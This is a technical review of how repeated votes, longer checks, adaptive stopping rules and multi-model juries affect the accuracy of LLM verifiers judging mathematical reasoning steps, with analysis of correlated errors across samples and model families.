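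Longer checks can also make a verifier worse. On 200 Omni-MATH solutions from ProcessBench, ThinkPRM kept improving as it reasoned for longer, but an untrained judge based on the same model got worse after 16,000 tokens. Khalifa and colleagues found that the untrained judge's accurate replies were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000. The judge often repeated itself or started solving the problem from scratch. Fine-tuning on 1,000 example checks cut the share of unusable replies from 13–19% to about 2%.

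Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that ThinkPRM became more likely to reject later steps once it had judged one step incorrect. If that judgment was wrong, a longer check in the same context may carry the mistake forward, whereas an independent sample starts without it. This is a reason to keep some parallel votes even when longer reasoning helps.

Rechecking looks much better in *Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Five verifiers first locate the earliest error independently. Each then rereads its own answer and reasoning and tries again, without seeing the others' work. The process stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the majority location has stayed the same for three rounds and its share of the votes has not fallen. The table gives balanced F1 on ProcessBench. In the debate method, the verifiers read one another's answers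 once before answering again.

| Verifier | One greedy verdict | Majority of five | Debate | Repeated self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 54.8 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 48.9 | 57.6 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 35.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | 17.6 | 17.7 | 22.5 |

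The majority vote used five calls per solution, while self-checking used between 15 and 50, and its later calls also included the earlier reasoning as input. From the second round on, the self-checking prompt also added a warning that the first verifier might be wrong and a request to find any error, however minor. A stricter prompt can raise the catch rate by itself, so the jump for Llama 3.1 8B may be due as much to the wording as to the rechecking.

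An ablation with DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B is closer to a fair comparison. A single verifier that rechecked its own work, which takes three to ten calls under the same stopping rule, scored between 53 and 56, compared with 48.9 for five parallel votes. The two methods still used different prompts, and a majority of five votes with the stricter prompt would show how much of the gain comes from the prompt.

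### More verdicts or more solutions

If a user wants only the right final answer, more solutions may be a better purchase than more checking. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal compute. One method is self-consistency. The other samples a smaller number of solutions, S, collects V verdicts on each, and keeps the solution with the highest average score. Measured in solutions, its cost is

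cost = S × (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a verdict divided by the length of a solution. For the trained verifiers in the study, λ was 2, so a solution with 32 verdicts cost as much as 65 solutions without any. A budget of 130 solutions could therefore buy 130 unchecked solutions, 14 with four verdicts each, or two with 32 verdicts each.

Earlier work compared the methods at the same number of solutions, which leaves out the compute used for verdicts. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 verdicts per solution needed a quarter as many solutions to match self-consistency. When Singhi and colleagues counted the verdicts, it needed eight times as much compute as self-consistency to match it, and 128 times as much to do 3.8% better. They used 128 problems from MATH, so the gain is at most five problems.

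Other models and tasks showed the same pattern:

| Solver and verifier | Problems | Compute to match self-consistency | Compute for the reported gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, untrained | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
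| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |

Self-consistency does better at first because extra solutions take little compute, but for Llama-3.1-8B it stopped improving at around 128 solutions. By then the most common answer has usually settled, and if it is wrong, more solutions will not fix it. A verifier can still pick out a correct answer that only a few solutions reach, so verification helped most on hard problems, with relative gains of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. The trained verifier matched an untrained one with up to 16 times less compute.

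Singhi and colleagues then found that, for a total compute budget C, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of verdicts per solution in proportion to C^0.39. Multiplying the budget by ten therefore multiplies the best number of solutions by about 3.7 and the best number of verdicts per solution by about 2.5.

Their verdicts covered whole solutions, and voting on each step separately takes more compute. Suppose a trace has ten steps and each check is a third as long as the trace. Sixteen votes on every step then take as much compute as generating about 53 more solutions. For problems with a short numerical answer, that much checking is hard to justify until the accuracy of self-consistency has levelled off.

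Sampling more traces and counting their final answers does not help with proofs, which have no final answer to count, or when a user needs to know whether one particular trace is sound. In these cases, compute can go to longer checks or more votes, and the remaining way to save it is to give fewer votes to steps that do not need them.

### Stopping when one verdict leads by k

Instead of fixing the number of votes, a system can keep sampling verdicts on a step until "correct" or "incorrect" is ahead by k votes. Suppose each vote is right with probability q, independently of the others. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right verdict k ahead, and let w be the number of wrong votes in it. Its probability is q^(w + k) × (1 − q)^w. Reversing every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong verdict k ahead and has probability (1 − q)^(w + k) × q^w. The first is (q/(1 − q))^k times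 as likely as the second, whatever the value of w. The total probabilities of the two outcomes must have the same ratio, so the probability R of stopping on the right verdict is

R = q^k/(q^k + (1 − q)^k).

The average number of votes follows from the lead of the right verdict. Each vote changes that lead by 2q − 1 on average. At the end, the lead is k with probability R and −k otherwise, which averages k(2R − 1). Dividing one by the other gives

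average number of votes = k(2R − 1)/(2q − 1),

or k² if q is exactly one half.

If each vote is right with probability q = 0.8 and voting stops once one verdict leads by k = 3 votes, the probability R that this verdict is right is 64/65, or 98.5%, and the average is 4.8 votes. A fixed majority of nine is right 98.0% of the time and a majority of eleven 98.8%, so stopping early takes about half as many votes for similar accuracy. The reduction comes from the 52% of steps on which the first three votes agree. About 5% of steps need more than nine votes, so the system needs a limit on votes per step and a rule for steps that reach it.

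The same formulas apply when q is below one half:

| Chance that one vote is right | Chance of stopping on the right verdict (k = 3) | Average number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 98.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 77.1% | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 9.0 |
| 0.4 | 22.9% | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 3.7 |

When each vote has only a 10% chance of catching a flaw, the rule stops after as few votes as it does on a step that the verifier judges correctly 90% of the time, but usually with the wrong verdict. The number of votes therefore shows how divided the verifier is, but not which side is right. A larger k makes such errors more likely. At q = 0.2, raising k from 3 to 5 cuts the chance of the right verdict from 1.5% to 0.1%.

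The size of the lead is also the wrong thing to track if the pass rate and catch rate differ, because an acceptance and an objection then carry different weight as evidence. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test instead updates the odds after every vote and stops when they cross an upper or lower limit. Suppose the lenient verifier, with a pass rate of 0.9 and a catch rate of 0.4, checks steps of which 20% are flawed. The odds that a step is correct start at 4, rise by 50% with each acceptance and fall by 75% with each objection. Accepting a step with 99% confidence therefore takes eight acceptances in a row, while rejecting one with 90% confidence takes three objections in a row.

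This corrects for the verifier's average leniency but still treats all flaws as equally hard to detect. A flaw with a 10% chance of detection per check would pass eight checks in a row 43% of the time, compared with 1.7% for a flaw with the average detection rate.

Early stopping also saves little when one call labels every step, because calls must continue until every step is settled. For ten steps with q = 0.8 and k = 3, that takes about ten calls on average, no fewer than a fixed majority would need. To save compute, the system has to send only the unsettled steps back to the verifier.

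### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the lead-by-k rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and their system, MAKER, completed all of them without a mistake. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini proposed the next move and the resulting position instead of giving a verdict, and a proposal won when it had three more votes than any other.

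If every vote is right with probability q, the chance of getting through s steps without an error is

(1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k)^(−s).

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, a run of a million steps with one vote per step would almost certainly contain an error. If the winning answer must lead by k = 2 votes, the whole run succeeds 35% of the time, and with k = 3 this rises to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per step.

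The task suited voting unusually well. The prompt gave the full strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each call had to follow a simple instruction with one right answer, given only the current position and the previous move. The steps were also similar, and the error rate per step did not rise noticeably as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. Because they knew every correct move in advance, they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps before choosing the model and k.

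Errors rarely fell on the same step. In two independent runs on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both. MAKER also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens and sampled again. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. These replies had little effect on the average error rate, but they were concentrated on certain steps. Without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independent errors would produce.

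Step 10,241 in MAKER shows how much the voting format matters. It needed 18 votes, far more than any other step. In the sample replies for its two losing proposals, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and chose the same illegal move, but gave different resulting positions. MAKER required an exact match on both the move and the position, so it counted these replies as separate proposals, and the correct proposal won. A vote between "correct" and "incorrect" would have counted both mistakes as votes for the same answer.

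Steps in a hard proof have few of these advantages. They vary widely in difficulty, they come with no procedure for checking them, and there is only one possible wrong verdict on each. Meyerson and colleagues state the main requirement informally as a correct answer being likely to appear and no wrong answer being more likely. A step whose flaw the verifier usually overlooks fails that requirement, and one such step is enough to invalidate a long trace.

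They also tried a more general version in which the model itself breaks a problem into parts, and other model calls vote on the proposed breakdowns and solutions. With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. Arithmetic has exact answers, so the experiment is little evidence of how well the method would work on proofs.

### Spending more on difficult or disputed steps

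Lead-by-k stopping gives more votes to steps where the verifier's votes are split. A system that is still writing its solution can instead make more attempts at steps that are hard for the solver. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) does this with a process reward model that scores each proposed step from 0 to 1. One version accepts a step with probability equal to its score, and another accepts it if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. After a rejection, the solver writes the step again.

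If a proposed step has an average chance A of acceptance, the solver needs 1/A attempts on average. That is 1.25 attempts at an 80% chance and ten at a 10% chance, so harder steps get more attempts without anyone having to estimate their difficulty beforehand. After 32 failed attempts, the system can give up, keep the candidate with the highest score, return to the previous step or restart the solution.

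Uscidda and colleagues tested the method on 500 MATH problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the solver and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the verifier. It matched the best result of beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and extends the most promising ones, while generating about 50 times fewer tokens. With the largest budget, it was more than 10% more accurate. The token count includes rejected steps but not the computation used by the verifier, which was seven times the size of the solver.

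LATTS has the same weakness as lead-by-k stopping. If the verifier scores a flawed step highly, the step passes at the first attempt without further checking. A sound step that the verifier scores low may use all 32 attempts.

For a finished trace, the most direct approach is to send disputed steps to a better check. OSVerify does this with extra votes on each objection, and progressive splitting of proofs applies the closest reading only to proofs that have passed the earlier rounds. Suppose a system gets three short verdicts from the lenient verifier on every step and sends any step with an objection to a long check. The long check uses ten times as much compute as a short one, passes 95% of sound steps and catches 80% of flawed ones. If 20% of steps are flawed and the checks are independent, the options compare as follows.

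| Method | Cost per step, in short checks | Sound steps accepted | Flawed steps rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine short checks | 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 42 |
| Three short checks, then a long check of disputed steps | 6.7 | 98.6% | 62.7% | 77 |
| Long check of every step | 10 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 87 |

Running the long check only on disputed steps beats the majority vote with less compute, and it accepts more sound steps than running the long check on every step. However, all three short verdicts accept 22% of flawed steps, so those steps never get the long check. For hard flaws, which each short verdict has a 10% chance of catching, that share is 73%.

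A random sample of undisputed steps should therefore get the long check too. In this example, checking one in ten of them would add compute equal to about 0.6 short checks per step. A sample this small would miss most of the hidden flaws, but it would give an estimate of how many of them the long check can detect. If the estimate is high, the user should move compute from the short votes to longer checks of every step.

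## Errors that all the samples share

Extra votes remove the mistakes a verifier makes by chance but not the ones it makes every time. Researchers have measured how common these shared errors are among repeated samples of one model and among different models. Most measurements concern final answers or tasks outside mathematics, and the results depend heavily on the task.

### Sound algebra in an unfamiliar form

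Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested verifiers on linear equations, where a program can check every line exactly. They generated solutions to equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 in two forms. The standard form collects the terms and divides. The altered form adds a valid detour, such as doubling both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, or squaring both sides and then checking each candidate in the original equation. A third of the traces were sound, a third contained an error and reached a wrong answer, and a third contained an error but reached the right answer, like the die trace.

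For each trace, the verifier reported whether the final answer was right, whether the whole trace was valid, and which step was the first to fail. The table covers the verdict on the whole trace, which the paper calls "step-level accuracy". It compares a single run with the majority verdict of seven runs, and the last column averages the results for the two kinds of flawed trace.

| Verifier | Sound standard traces accepted: one run → seven votes | Sound altered traces accepted | Flawed altered traces rejected |
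|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.3% → 100% | 24.4% → 18.6% | 71.9% → 37.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.9% → 100% | 16.1% → 18.3% | 71.0% → 71.3% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 92.2% → 99.7% | 14.7% → 11.9% | 87.8% → 51.1% |

On standard traces, voting removed nearly all the false rejections, so those were chance mistakes. On altered traces, a single run rejected between 75.6% and 85.3% of sound solutions, and voting barely changed those rates. Mazdarani and Toxtli call this template sensitivity, because the verifiers seem to treat the first unfamiliar transformation as an error.

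Voting also cut GPT-OSS 20B's overall accuracy on altered traces from 54.06% to 31.11%. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting reinforces a wrong heuristic, but that explains little of the drop. If voting had made the model more likely to reject unusual algebra, it would have rejected more flawed traces as well as more sound ones. Instead, it rejected far fewer flawed traces.

The comparison has two other problems. Decoding changed along with the number of votes, since the single runs were deterministic and the seven votes were sampled at a temperature of 0.3. Mazdarani and Toxtli also took a separate majority on each of the three questions, and the results contradict each other. For sound altered traces, the majority verdict from GPT-OSS 20B was "valid" in only 18.6% of cases but "no faulty step" in 95.8%, so at least 77% of these traces were judged invalid with no invalid step. This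 can happen when the samples are closely split and place the error at different steps, but it seems unlikely to happen so often. The experiment is good evidence that voting does not eliminate template sensitivity, and weaker evidence that it halves the number of flaws a verifier catches.

Mazdarani and Toxtli fine-tuned each verifier on 27,000 labelled traces, two thirds of them altered, and this helped one model, Qwen3-14B, a great deal. Its accuracy at locating the first error in altered traces, or reporting that there was none, rose from 14.35% to 44.91%, and seven votes raised it to 81.67%. The training traces used the same six kinds of detour as the test, so Qwen3-14B may have learned those detours rather than how to judge unfamiliar algebra.

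The same method failed with the other two models. Voting lowered the fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on whole altered traces from 69.4% to 47.6%. After fine-tuning, Phi-4-Reasoning accepted flawed altered traces more often, rejecting 43% of them in a single run and none with seven votes.

### Wrong in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used trivia and science questions to study errors that recur in every sample. For each question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding and 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, and inconsistent if the greedy answer was wrong and the samples varied at all in meaning.

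Across nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes overall, but drawing more samples would expose a smaller share of their mistakes than of smaller models' mistakes. The models date from 2024, and nobody has repeated the comparison with verdicts on steps.

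Methods that rely on disagreement cannot detect these errors. One such method, semantic entropy, measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the science questions, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 88% of the time if the error was inconsistent, but 46% of the time if it was self-consistent, which is slightly worse than chance.

A much stronger model has a similar problem when judging whole proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Taking a majority of five judgments did not fix this, and neither did putting a correct solution in the prompt. If every proof had the same 15% chance of being accepted in each judgment, a majority of five would have accepted about one of the 48.

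Giving the verifier the relevant facts may not help either. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) describes a model that checked a solution to an altered word problem, in which Sara earns $4 for each lawn she mows after the first four. The solution included pay for every lawn. The model quoted the condition word for word, but still marked the solution as matching it and declared the solution sound.

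Shared errors on easy problems are rare enough to ignore. In the same study, three large open models solved GSM8K problems several times each. All the samples agreed in 1,082 of 1,170 cases, and only one of those unanimous answers was wrong.

### Changing the prompt

If identical prompts lead to identical mistakes, giving each sample a different prompt might help. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad competition (AIMO 3), which has 50 olympiad-level problems with numerical answers. GPT-OSS-120B made eight attempts at each problem, and a weighted vote chose the answer. All eight attempts used the same prompt in the baseline, while in the mixtures some had instructions to start with small cases, work backwards, or classify the problem first.

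| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All original (average of 21 runs) | 39.3 |
| Five original, three others | 40 |
| Three original, five others | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| All "small cases" | 37 |
| All "work backwards" | 39 |
| All "classify first" | 36 |

Nitarach gives two reasons why the mixtures failed to help. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 already makes the attempts vary, so new prompts add little variety. The alternative prompts are also weaker, so the loss in accuracy outweighs the gain in independence. New prompts should help most at a temperature of 0.5, where the samples vary less, but mixing prompts there gave 36, compared with 38 for the original prompt.

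These differences are small. The baseline's standard deviation was 1.7 problems, and most alternatives had only one run. A prompt that told the model to write code scored 41 on its first run, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it.

Nitarach's evidence that the errors were already independent does not hold up. He estimated the correlation between attempts separately for each problem, and all 19 estimates were negative. However, his formula gives a negative number for any data. Suppose c of N attempts at a problem are right, and write h for c/N. The estimate is

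(c(c − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − h²)/(h(1 − h)),

which simplifies to −1/(N − 1) whatever the value of c. Eight attempts always give −0.143 and three always give −0.5. The formula is also undefined when every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong, so the analysis left out the problems on which all the attempts failed together. Measuring the correlation requires comparing results across problems, because a shared error shows up as a problem that most attempts get wrong.

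Wrong answers do appear to have clustered. The competition's hosts estimated that 20 attempts would include a right answer on about 45.5 problems, six more than the average voted score. Part of that gap comes from having 20 attempts instead of eight, but on some problems a more popular wrong answer must have outvoted the right one.

Rewording a prompt is a small change when the question stays the same. In the image-reasoning experiments of Sinha and colleagues, the three judges each answered a different question about a step. They may therefore have noticed different faults, but the experiments did not measure how much their errors overlapped.

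In *AURORA*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) apply prompt diversity to judging mathematical steps. Some prompts contain different worked examples, and others tell the judge to read the question again. For each prompt, they sample several sets of verdicts and take the majority on each step, then average the majorities over the prompts. Voting within a prompt reduces chance variation, and averaging across prompts is meant to dilute the bias from any one prompt. Neither would remove a bias in the model itself. The judge also sees the correct final answer, which makes its task easier than that of a verifier checking an unsolved problem.

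### A jury of models that solve the problem

Another remedy is to collect votes from different models. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem. Three jurors, which were models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5), then solved the problem once each, without seeing the solutions or one another's work. The method picked the solution whose final answer matched the answers of the most jurors, and broke ties using Qwen3-235B's most common answer.

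On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, self-consistency over the 12 solutions was right on 11 (36.7%) and the jury on 17 (56.7%). No selector could have done better than the jury, because none of the other 13 problems had a correct solution among its 12. The next table gives the results on all seven benchmarks. Its last two columns come from a test in which all four models simply answered the questions.

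| Benchmark | Self-consistency | Jury | All four agree on a wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 97.2% | 1.4% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 4.0% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% | 76.9% |
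| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% | 70.2% |

Part of the gain on AIME 2024 may come from the jurors' ability rather than their independence. When the four models answered directly, their majority answer was right on 70% of the problems, so the jury could solve problems that Qwen3-235B usually missed. Liu therefore also compared panels of different models with panels of repeated samples from one model, matched for average accuracy. On AIME 2024 the mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate. On AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points, so independence helped little or not at all there.

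Liu calls the rate at which every model gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor, because no rule based on agreement can detect those errors. His formula for it assumes that each problem has its own probability q of being solved by any given juror. The values of q follow a beta distribution, with average p and enough spread to reproduce the measured correlation r between the jurors' errors. A juror who is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer with probability s. For N jurors,

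floor = s^N × the product, over j from 0 to N − 1, of ((1 − p)k + j)/(k + j), where k = 1/r − 1.

The product is the probability that all N jurors are wrong, and s^N is the probability that they then all pick the popular wrong answer. For example, four jurors who are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 (so k is 1), are all wrong on 0.3 × 1.3/2 × 2.3/3 × 3.3/4, or 12.3%, of problems, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. But if s is one half, they all pick the popular wrong answer on only 0.8% of problems.

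When several wrong answers are popular, as in multiple-choice tests, Liu replaces s^N with a sum of the corresponding terms, one for each of those answers. The predictions then differ from the measured floors by an average of 0.9 percentage points. On OlympiadBench, the formula predicts 2.2%, about half the true rate.

All four models agreed on only 16 AIME problems, so the absence of errors there is weak evidence that unanimous answers are almost never wrong on competition mathematics. Even if 17% of such agreements were wrong, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no error in 16. OlympiadBench is a better guide to hard mathematics because it has about 360 unanimous answers, of which 7.5% were wrong.

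Liu also read the six GPQA questions on which all four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two had been misgraded. The errors on the other four came from a convention or assumption that the models shared. For example, all four models gave an enthalpy of formation per mole, as textbooks usually do, but the answer key gave it per gram.

### Nine judges choosing among fixed labels

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reaches a much less favourable conclusion about panels. Its nine judges, which come from seven model families, decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label is the one that most of 100 human annotators chose.

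Over 1,000 pairs, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

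All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. They were all wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of those they all chose the same wrong label. Independent judges of this quality would all be wrong on fewer than one pair in 1,000.

Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or estimating their individual error patterns, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy expected if their errors were independent. Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and raising the temperature barely changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason before answering raised it to 0.456. All nine judges received the same new prompt in each of these tests, so the experiment did not test the effect of giving each judge a different one.

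### Why a panel helped in one study and not the other

The jurors' errors were more correlated than the judges', so lower correlation cannot explain the difference. In Liu's experiments, the average correlation was 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families. By the effective-votes formula, four jurors with a correlation of 0.47 are worth only 1.7 independent votes.

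The task can account for only a little of the correlation between the judges' errors. A competition problem has one right answer, whereas the right label for a pair of sentences depends partly on how people read them, and the annotators often disagreed. A model that reads a sentence differently from most annotators is counted as wrong. But even on the 179 pairs for which at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

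The form of the answer probably matters more. The jurors' wrong answers could scatter, while the judges had only two wrong labels to choose from. Liu's own results point the same way. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, and the jurors agreed on a wrong one 14.3% of the time, far more often than on any benchmark with open answers. (Its questions also cover other subjects, so the format may not be the only cause.)

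The jurors also solved each problem themselves, without reading a shared solution. The judges all assessed the same text, so a misleading argument in it can mislead every judge in the same way. Neither study tested this effect directly. To isolate it, a researcher could have the same models solve a set of problems and, separately, judge one fixed solution to each.

The two studies also use different baselines. Liu compares the jury with repeated samples from one model, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compares the panel with its best member. The studies agree on the second comparison when members differ greatly in ability, because Liu acknowledges that such a jury does not beat its strongest member.

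Neither study measures votes on reasoning steps. A verdict on a mathematical step, like a competition answer, is usually right or wrong regardless of how anyone reads it. It is otherwise closer to the sentence task, because the verifiers all read the same argument and choose from a fixed set of labels. Wrong verdicts on a step are all the same, so s in Liu's formula is 1. The four jurors in the example would then be unanimously wrong 12.3% of the time instead of 0.8%.

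### Verifiers from different families

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a setting closer to step verdicts, in which two models judge whether fixed claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

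If two verifiers each miss 20% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of flaws get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both miss rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%, so a modest improvement in accuracy can help more than using a less similar second verifier.

Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families. To compare families, they used a probe, a simple classifier, to read each verdict from the model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a model's family does little to predict how often it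 will share false acceptances with another model.

Other studies of judging confirm that model family is a poor guide to which models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the three most correlated pairs all crossed family lines, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) measured how often errors coincide, on a scale where 0 means as often as chance predicts and 1 means always. A large Qwen model and a Gemma model scored 0.78, compared with 0.52 for two Qwen models of different sizes. The Qwen and Gemma models were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

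Strong models may be especially likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or if they were individually more accurate. The measure includes only questions that both models got wrong, so strong models do not score higher just because they agree on correct answers.

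*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), by contrast, found little overlap between different judges' errors. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on judging whether AI agents' work met written requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, even though the judges had fixed labels to choose from. This may be partly because the judges differed in strictness. A strict judge mostly errs by rejecting good work and a lenient one by accepting bad work, so their mistakes fall on different items.

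The same thing could make a mixed panel look more useful than it is. In the proof-search system of *Viva La Vida*, a Gemini verifier approved three of twelve attempts at an open problem, while a GPT verifier rejected every attempt. With Gemini alone, the system would have announced a solution three times. The paper credits disagreement between the models for preventing this, but the GPT verifier would have blocked the three approvals by itself. A strict judge helps a panel avoid false claims, but these twelve attempts do not show whether that judge would accept a correct proof.

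Whether the verifier and the solver share a family seems to matter more. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 21 models as verifiers of whole solutions. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. For recent reasoning models, checking solutions from another family brought the largest gains, and checking their own brought almost none. A single verifier should therefore come from a different family than the solver.

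Self-consistent errors also seem to differ between models, at least on factual questions. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer. The second model would not necessarily catch the other 90%, since it might still give the same wrong answer in most samples or give a different wrong answer. The researchers detected more of these errors by combining a probe of the model that wrote the answer with a probe of a second model. The largest improvements came from a second model that was both larger and from another family.

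### What is known about votes on steps

A few studies take votes on individual steps, but they leave the main question open. Guo and colleagues compared votes on the position of the first error with human labels. On 300 solutions from PRM800K, a dataset of step labels for MATH problems, a majority vote raised the balanced F1 of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B from 46.2 to 55.1, so a good deal of this model's error was random. Debate between the verifiers reached only 51.2 and also did worse than voting for this model on the two other datasets, possibly because verifiers that read each other's mistakes start to share them. All the votes came from one model, so the experiment does not show whether a second model would have caught the remaining errors.

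*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) takes a majority on each step across very different sources. The reasoning traces predict whether switching off one gene affects another. Language models judge each step with different background material. Other models continue the trace from that step several times, and the step passes this test if at least half of the continuations reach the known answer. The two methods could fail in different ways, since continuing a trace doesn't require judging the step's wording.

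The judges and the continuations may share a source of error because both rely on the correct final answer. The judges see it, and the continuations pass only if they reach it. A wrong step that happens to lead to the right answer could therefore pass both checks. No expert labelled the steps, so the agreement among the sources can't show how often they were wrong about the same step.

*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) measures support for a step without using verdicts. It breaks several models' traces into steps, merges the matching ones and counts how many traces contain each. A mistake that several models make therefore gains support just as a correct step does. The method keeps rival conclusions visible with their support, so a reader can at least see where the traces disagreed.

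To settle whether different models make the same errors when judging steps, a study would need several models to judge the same expert-labelled steps many times each. For each flawed step that one model accepts in most of its judgments, the study could then report how often each of the other models accepts it. Hard2Verify already has suitable labels.

### Finding shared errors without labels

Contradictions can expose some shared errors without anyone knowing which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate at which both models accept the same false claim.

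After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that the check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared false acceptances in the models' text outputs, depending on the dataset. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Those answers are consistent, so they look the same as two correct verdicts. A verifier that rarely contradicts itself will therefore pass the check whether or not it is accurate.

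A user could try the same check on some mathematical steps. If a step concludes that n is even, the verifier can also judge a copy of the trace in which that step concludes that n is odd. Accepting both versions is a mistake unless the premises contradict each other. The check suits steps with a clear opposite but is harder to apply to steps that introduce a construction or cite a theorem.

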